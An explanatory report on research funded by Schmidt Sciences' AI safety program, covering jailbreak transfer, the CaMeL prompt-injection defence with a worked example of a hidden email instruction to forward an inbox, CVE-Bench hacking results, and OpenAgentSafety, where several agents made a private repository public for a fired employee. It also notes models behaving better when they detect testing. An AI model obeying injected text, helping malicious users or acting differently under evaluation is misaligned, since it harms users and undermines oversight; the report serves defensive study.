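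Hein and Geiping are studying how and why AI systems become less safe when they run for a long time, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Matthias Hein*. If systems do become less safe over time, a short test will overstate their safety, however well designed it is. Long tests cost more and produce far more material to check, which is one reason researchers use LLMs as judges. Flammarion's project is to build such judges for agent safety and test whether they are accurate and hard to fool, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Nicolas Flammarion*.

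Four projects are about groups of agents. An agent booking a holiday might have to negotiate with an airline's agent and a hotel's, and decide how much of its user's information to give each. Bagdasarian and Zilberstein want agents to judge how far they can trust one another and adjust their behaviour, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Eugene Bagdasarian*. One difficulty is that a malicious agent has reason to seem trustworthy. Judging by their titles, the other three projects involve game theory, evolving populations of agents, and privacy.

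### Attacks and misuse

Kolter is studying adversarial transfer, the tendency of an attack developed for one AI model to work on others. In 2023 he and his colleagues showed how to get around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Transfer is a serious problem for companies that keep their models closed, because an attacker can download an open model, spend as long as necessary finding text that gets past its safeguards, and then try the same text on a closed model.

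It isn't clear why attacks transfer between models. Models might share weaknesses because they learn from much the same internet text, because their designs are similar, or because companies train them to refuse requests in similar ways. Commercial models differ in all of these respects at once, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. Kolter plans to train a collection of LLMs himself and measure how far attacks transfer between them. Schmidt Sciences doesn't make clear what he will vary. He could, for example, train two models of the same design on different data and two of different designs on the same data. If attacks transferred easily between the second pair but rarely between the first, the data would be the more likely cause.

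If the project succeeds, researchers will understand the cause well enough to predict which models are vulnerable to the same attack. Developers could then try to remove the shared weakness, and they could learn something about similar models by testing one. The main limitation is that a university team can only train fairly small models, even with computing power from the Center for AI Safety, and the explanation might be different for the largest models.

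Two other projects are about attacks on agents. Sun's team at Ohio State wants to defend agents that operate a computer on their own, for example to manage files or browse the web. Tramèr will design guardrails against prompt injection and a formal programming framework to standardize them, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Florian Tramèr*. Kang will instead measure how well agents can carry out complex cyberattacks.

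### Guardrails, guarantees and values

Yoshua Bengio's project is about preventing harmful actions by AI systems, whereas most safety tests measure what a model could do. Schmidt Sciences' *Yoshua Bengio* describes quantitative guardrails that reduce risks and don't merely detect dangerous capabilities. These guardrails fit the "Cautious Scientist AI" in the project's title, which is Bengio's research agenda for giving strong guarantees that an AI system won't take harmful actions. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* links the agenda to the agency's plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems.

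Schmidt Sciences gives no technical details, but a quantitative guardrail would presumably estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. Such estimates might come from work like Bengio's separate project funded by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. In that project, he wants to train an AI to look for the hidden reasons behind what people say and to check how accurate its explanations are. The eventual aim is a guardrail for monitoring agents.

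The guardrail would have to be extremely accurate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a guardrail that blocks 99% of harmful actions and mistakenly blocks 1% of safe ones would stop 99 of the 100 harmful actions in every 100,000, along with 999 safe ones. People might well switch off a guardrail that blocked about ten safe actions for every harmful one. Kolter's problem could also affect Bengio's guardrail, which is "LLM-derived". If attacks transfer between LLMs, a text that fools the agent might fool the guardrail as well.

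Sharon Li's project seems to offer a different kind of guarantee, based on conformal methods. These are statistical techniques that can, for example, produce a set of answers with a 95% chance of including the right one. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used for calibration, and attackers look for cases that don't.

Leshinskaya's title is the only one of the 27 to mention morality. The project on deception and misinformation is probably about how AI misleads or persuades the public, since Costello, a presumed member of the team, is a psychologist known for experiments in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories. It could instead be about models that deceive their developers.

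### What gets little attention

Of the 27 projects, 13 involve AI agents. Ten are mainly about them, and the other three are among the five on attacks and misuse. Nearly half the titles mention tests, benchmarks or other measurements. This focus made sense in early 2025, when companies were starting to sell agents before there were good ways to test them.

Fewer of the grants went to research on how to train a model to have good aims. Leshinskaya's project may do some of this, and Koyejo's covers the effect of training choices on safety, but most of the others study models that have already been trained. No project title mentions overseeing systems more capable than people, which Schmidt Sciences has since made one of the program's aims. Research on LLM judges is relevant to this, but a judge is an easier case when people can check its verdicts against their own opinions.

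The titles also don't mention a problem that may be more awkward for the measurement projects. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Removing leaked questions doesn't solve this, and a longer or better designed benchmark does so only if the model can't distinguish it from ordinary use. The projects may still address the problem, and Hein's or Flammarion's could easily run into it.

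The grants also don't cover biological weapons, which the agenda excluded, or most everyday complaints about AI, such as bias and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. The main exception is a project on privacy, whose researchers are among those Schmidt Sciences hasn't named.

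## What has the funded research found?

A paper counts as a result of the first cohort only if its authors acknowledge Schmidt Sciences in it, or if Schmidt Sciences or the researcher has said that the grant supported it. A matching topic isn't enough, because a researcher with several funders can publish a paper on the subject of a grant without spending any of the grant on it.

At least four published results pass this test: a defence against prompt injection, a study of how reliable AI agents are, and two benchmarks, one for hacking and one for unsafe behaviour.

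### Prompt injection and CaMeL

Prompt injection works because an LLM reads all its input as one stream of text. When an agent opens an email, the model receives the sender's words alongside the user's instructions and cannot reliably tell which to follow. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's text as a command. According to Schmidt Sciences, researchers fooled Atlas, OpenAI's web-browsing assistant, with text hidden in ordinary web pages within hours of its release.

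Many proposed defences use more AI to detect malicious text. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks this can't provide security, because if a filter catches 99% of attacks, a determined attacker can look for the 1% it misses.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a March 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti, Tramèr and eight colleagues, describes CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a defense that doesn't depend on detecting attacks. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to keep untrusted text away from the model that issues commands and have a second model, which can't issue commands, read it instead.

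Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a contract. The first model, called the privileged model, sees only this request and writes a short program to fetch the email, get Bob's address from it, and send the contract there. A second, quarantined model then reads the email and returns the address. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model has no tools to carry it out, and the privileged model never sees it. The instruction also can't add a step to the program, which was finished before the quarantined model read the email.

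This still leaves one weakness, which Willison's original design did not address. The hidden line could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the contract would go to the attacker. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that tags each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. If a rule allows contracts to go only to trusted recipients, the interpreter stops the message or asks the user to approve it.

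Debenedetti and his colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that he and Tramèr had helped to create. Its simulated tasks include banking, travel and messaging. According to the paper's abstract, agents completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence.

On the same page, Schmidt Sciences says both that CaMeL resists "nearly all known exploits" and that it fends off all known attacks. The first claim is closer to the truth. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that two attacks counted as successful in the original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, and the attacker had changed the document. The CaMeL team considered this outside what the system was meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly scored this as a successful attack.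 CaMeL stopped every other attack in the evaluation, but these all came from one benchmark, and the CaMeL team said it had not solved the problem.

Later tests suggest that the protection can reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes by much more than the original figures imply. In *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a rival defence, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. Garby and colleagues, who also have a rival system, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. It succeeded in 18 of 48 runs with its security rules switched on, and in about twice as many with them off. They attribute the difference to rules so strict that many tasks became impossible. These tests used different models and settings from the original, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt the software, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they do show how much CaMeL's success on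 ordinary tasks depends on the choice of rules.

The rules are hard to do without. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs an action that the user's task would never involve, and separating the two models is generally enough to stop it. The other 47 are harder to stop. Garby and colleagues found that a few attacks succeeded with the rules off and none with them on.

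Somebody has to write and maintain those rules, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything. Willison was nervous about any system that requires ordinary people to think about security policies. CaMeL is also poorly suited to tasks where the user wants the agent to do whatever a document says. The guarantee has no formal proof, and Garby and colleagues describe gaps in the tracking, including one where a secret leaks through a step that the program skips.

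Several groups extended the design in 2026. These papers match the topic of Tramèr's grant, which doesn't make them results of it.

Tramèr co-wrote one of them, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one, but CaMeL keeps the screen's contents from its privileged model. The team had that model write a plan in advance, with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo.

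The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts worked. With a single attempt, that figure fell to 28%. An attacker can't add steps to the plan but can still trick the model that looks at the screen into taking the wrong branch, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that several agents can each use CaMeL correctly and still be unsafe together, because one agent can pass on text from an untrusted source that the next treats as an instruction from its user. The team addressed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new version. The new version made the agents less useful,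 but only modestly so for the strongest models.

CaMeL applies a rule only when the agent is about to use a tool, so a long task can fail at the last step because the plan never included a required approval. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the task starts and sends any fault back to the model to repair.

### Why accurate agents can still be unreliable

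An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time still fails about 10% of ten-step tasks, if the steps are independent. Users can't tell from this average which tasks will fail, or whether a failed task would fail again on another attempt.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure these other qualities separately from accuracy. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics.

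| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of a task go the same way? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does the agent cope when conditions change? | Tool failures, changed formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | Does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

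The team tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, reworded it in five ways, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

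Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well but did worse when tasks were reworded in ways a person would hardly notice. They became better at estimating how often they would succeed, but on GAIA they mostly became worse at predicting which tasks they would get right. The most recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

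The team has since added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and the pattern has held. All the new models were noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on the GAIA benchmark. Stronger models have come out since.

The update also corrected two mistakes. First, the formula for consistent outcomes had given zero to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result. The new formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five now scores 0.36, and one that always succeeds, or always fails, scores 1. Second, agents could find the GAIA answers, some in a file they had access to and some on public websites. The team blocked access to both.

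It's unclear how to compare a rise in accuracy with a rise in a reliability score. Robustness was also already near its maximum for many models, leaving little room to improve. The tracker's figures are more informative. Its least accurate agent gets 17% of tasks right and its most accurate gets 80%, but their consistency scores are close, at 0.72 and 0.77. Their overall reliability scores are 0.69 and 0.85, and predictability accounts for about four fifths of that difference.

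Even the gain in predictability may partly reflect higher accuracy. The overall score uses the Brier score, which here is one minus the average squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always said it was 90% confident would score 0.33 at 17% accuracy and 0.83 at 80%, without having learned anything about its own limits. If higher accuracy does explain part of the gain, the real improvement in reliability is even smaller than the published one.

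The study's main weakness is that it used only two benchmarks, with one standard agent design for each. Other designs might give different results.

### Benchmarks for hacking and unsafe behaviour

Kang's group built *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) to measure whether agents can break into real web applications. The benchmark uses isolated copies of software with 40 publicly known flaws, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. An agent passes if it causes any of eight specified kinds of damage, which a program checks for. The agent gets no information about the flaw in one version of the test and the short public description in the other.

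In their results section, Zhu and colleagues report that the best agents, using GPT-4o and up to five attempts, succeeded on 13% of the flaws without the description and 25% with it. In the introduction, they give 13% as the figure with the description, and *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the original results as 10% and 12.5%.

Newer models can score far higher. In February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the original version of the benchmark, according to *CyberEvolver*. The comparison is rough, because the agents' software differed and a later audit found faults in the original scoring, which newer versions of the benchmark correct. The vulnerabilities it tests had also been public since 2024, so a 2026 model could have been trained on descriptions of them. Still, CVE-Bench went from very hard to nearly solved in eleven months. The program's staff had described this problem with safety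 benchmarks in the SAFE-AI agenda.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents cause harm while doing office work. The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand and used GPT-4o to expand the set to 356. The agents used real tools, including a browser and a code editor, on isolated copies of workplace websites. Some tasks included simulated colleagues or customers with bad intentions. In one, a fired employee asked the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did.

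The seven models behaved unsafely in 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini) of the tasks in which they reached a risky situation. In many tasks they didn't reach one, often because they couldn't log in or navigate a website. Across all 356 tasks, the rates were roughly 30% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 41% for o3-mini.

The ranking also depends on the scoring method. The 73% comes from an LLM judge, which counts attempts at harm as well as harm done. A second method uses scripts that check only for actual damage, such as a deleted file, and by that measure o3-mini was the safest of the seven, at 32%. Because the scripts ignore failed attempts, they can make an incompetent agent look safe. In a sample of GPT-4o's runs, human reviewers labeled 72% unsafe and the judge labeled only 36% unsafe, so the published rates are probably too low.

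All seven models now have successors, and the scores are of little use for judging how safe those newer models are. Even within the study, the change between generations was mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 was safer than Claude Sonnet 3.7 when users meant well, but more willing to help users with bad intentions.

### How much credit belongs to the grants?

| Result | Published | Link to Schmidt Sciences | Other support |
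|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | March 2025 | Statements by Schmidt Sciences and Tramèr | Google DeepMind |
| CVE-Bench | March 2025 | Acknowledgement by Zhu and colleagues | Open Philanthropy, the US AI Safety Institute, CloudLab |
| OpenAgentSafety | July 2025 | Acknowledgement by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, naming the program | The US defence research agency DARPA |
| Agent reliability | February 2026 | Acknowledgement by Rabanser and colleagues | Three Princeton funds, Coefficient Giving, computing credits from OpenAI and Google |

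CaMeL came out about six weeks after Schmidt Sciences announced the grants. Most of the work very probably came before the announcement, because ten people could hardly have designed, built and tested the system and written the paper in that time. Schmidt Sciences says the grant paid for researcher time and computing power, but doesn't say when the money arrived. Some of it may have paid for work after the paper's first release, since the paper appeared at an academic conference in 2026. The questions Tramèr faced during his application could have helped the project earlier. Willison and Nikolaou and colleagues both describe CaMeL as Google DeepMind's work. The grant seems to have helped a project that was already well under way.

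Foerster and colleagues published their paper eleven months after the announcement, about when one would expect results, but only its subject and Tramèr's name connect it to the grant.

The effect of Schmidt Sciences' money on CVE-Bench is even harder to isolate. An acknowledgement shows that a funder contributed, but not how much or whether the contribution changed anything. Open Philanthropy gave $800,000 for Kang's hacking benchmarks, more than twice the average Schmidt Sciences grant. The paper appeared only weeks after the Schmidt Sciences announcement. Reproducing its 40 flaws took 5 to 24 hours each, or 200 to 960 hours in total, and much of that work must have happened before February. Kang's group would probably have published something very similar without Schmidt Sciences.

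OpenAgentSafety is the paper most clearly linked to the grants. It has the same title as one of the 27 funded projects, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues thank the AI Safety Science program by name. The order of the published lists had suggested that the project belonged to Sap and Neubig, and their authorship of the paper confirms it. Two DARPA contracts also paid for part of the work.

Rabanser and colleagues had a full year after the announcement, so the timing is consistent with funding from the program. However, they thank Schmidt Sciences without naming the program. One of their other funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the same two philanthropies supported both the Princeton study and CVE-Bench. Neither paper indicates how the funders divided the costs.
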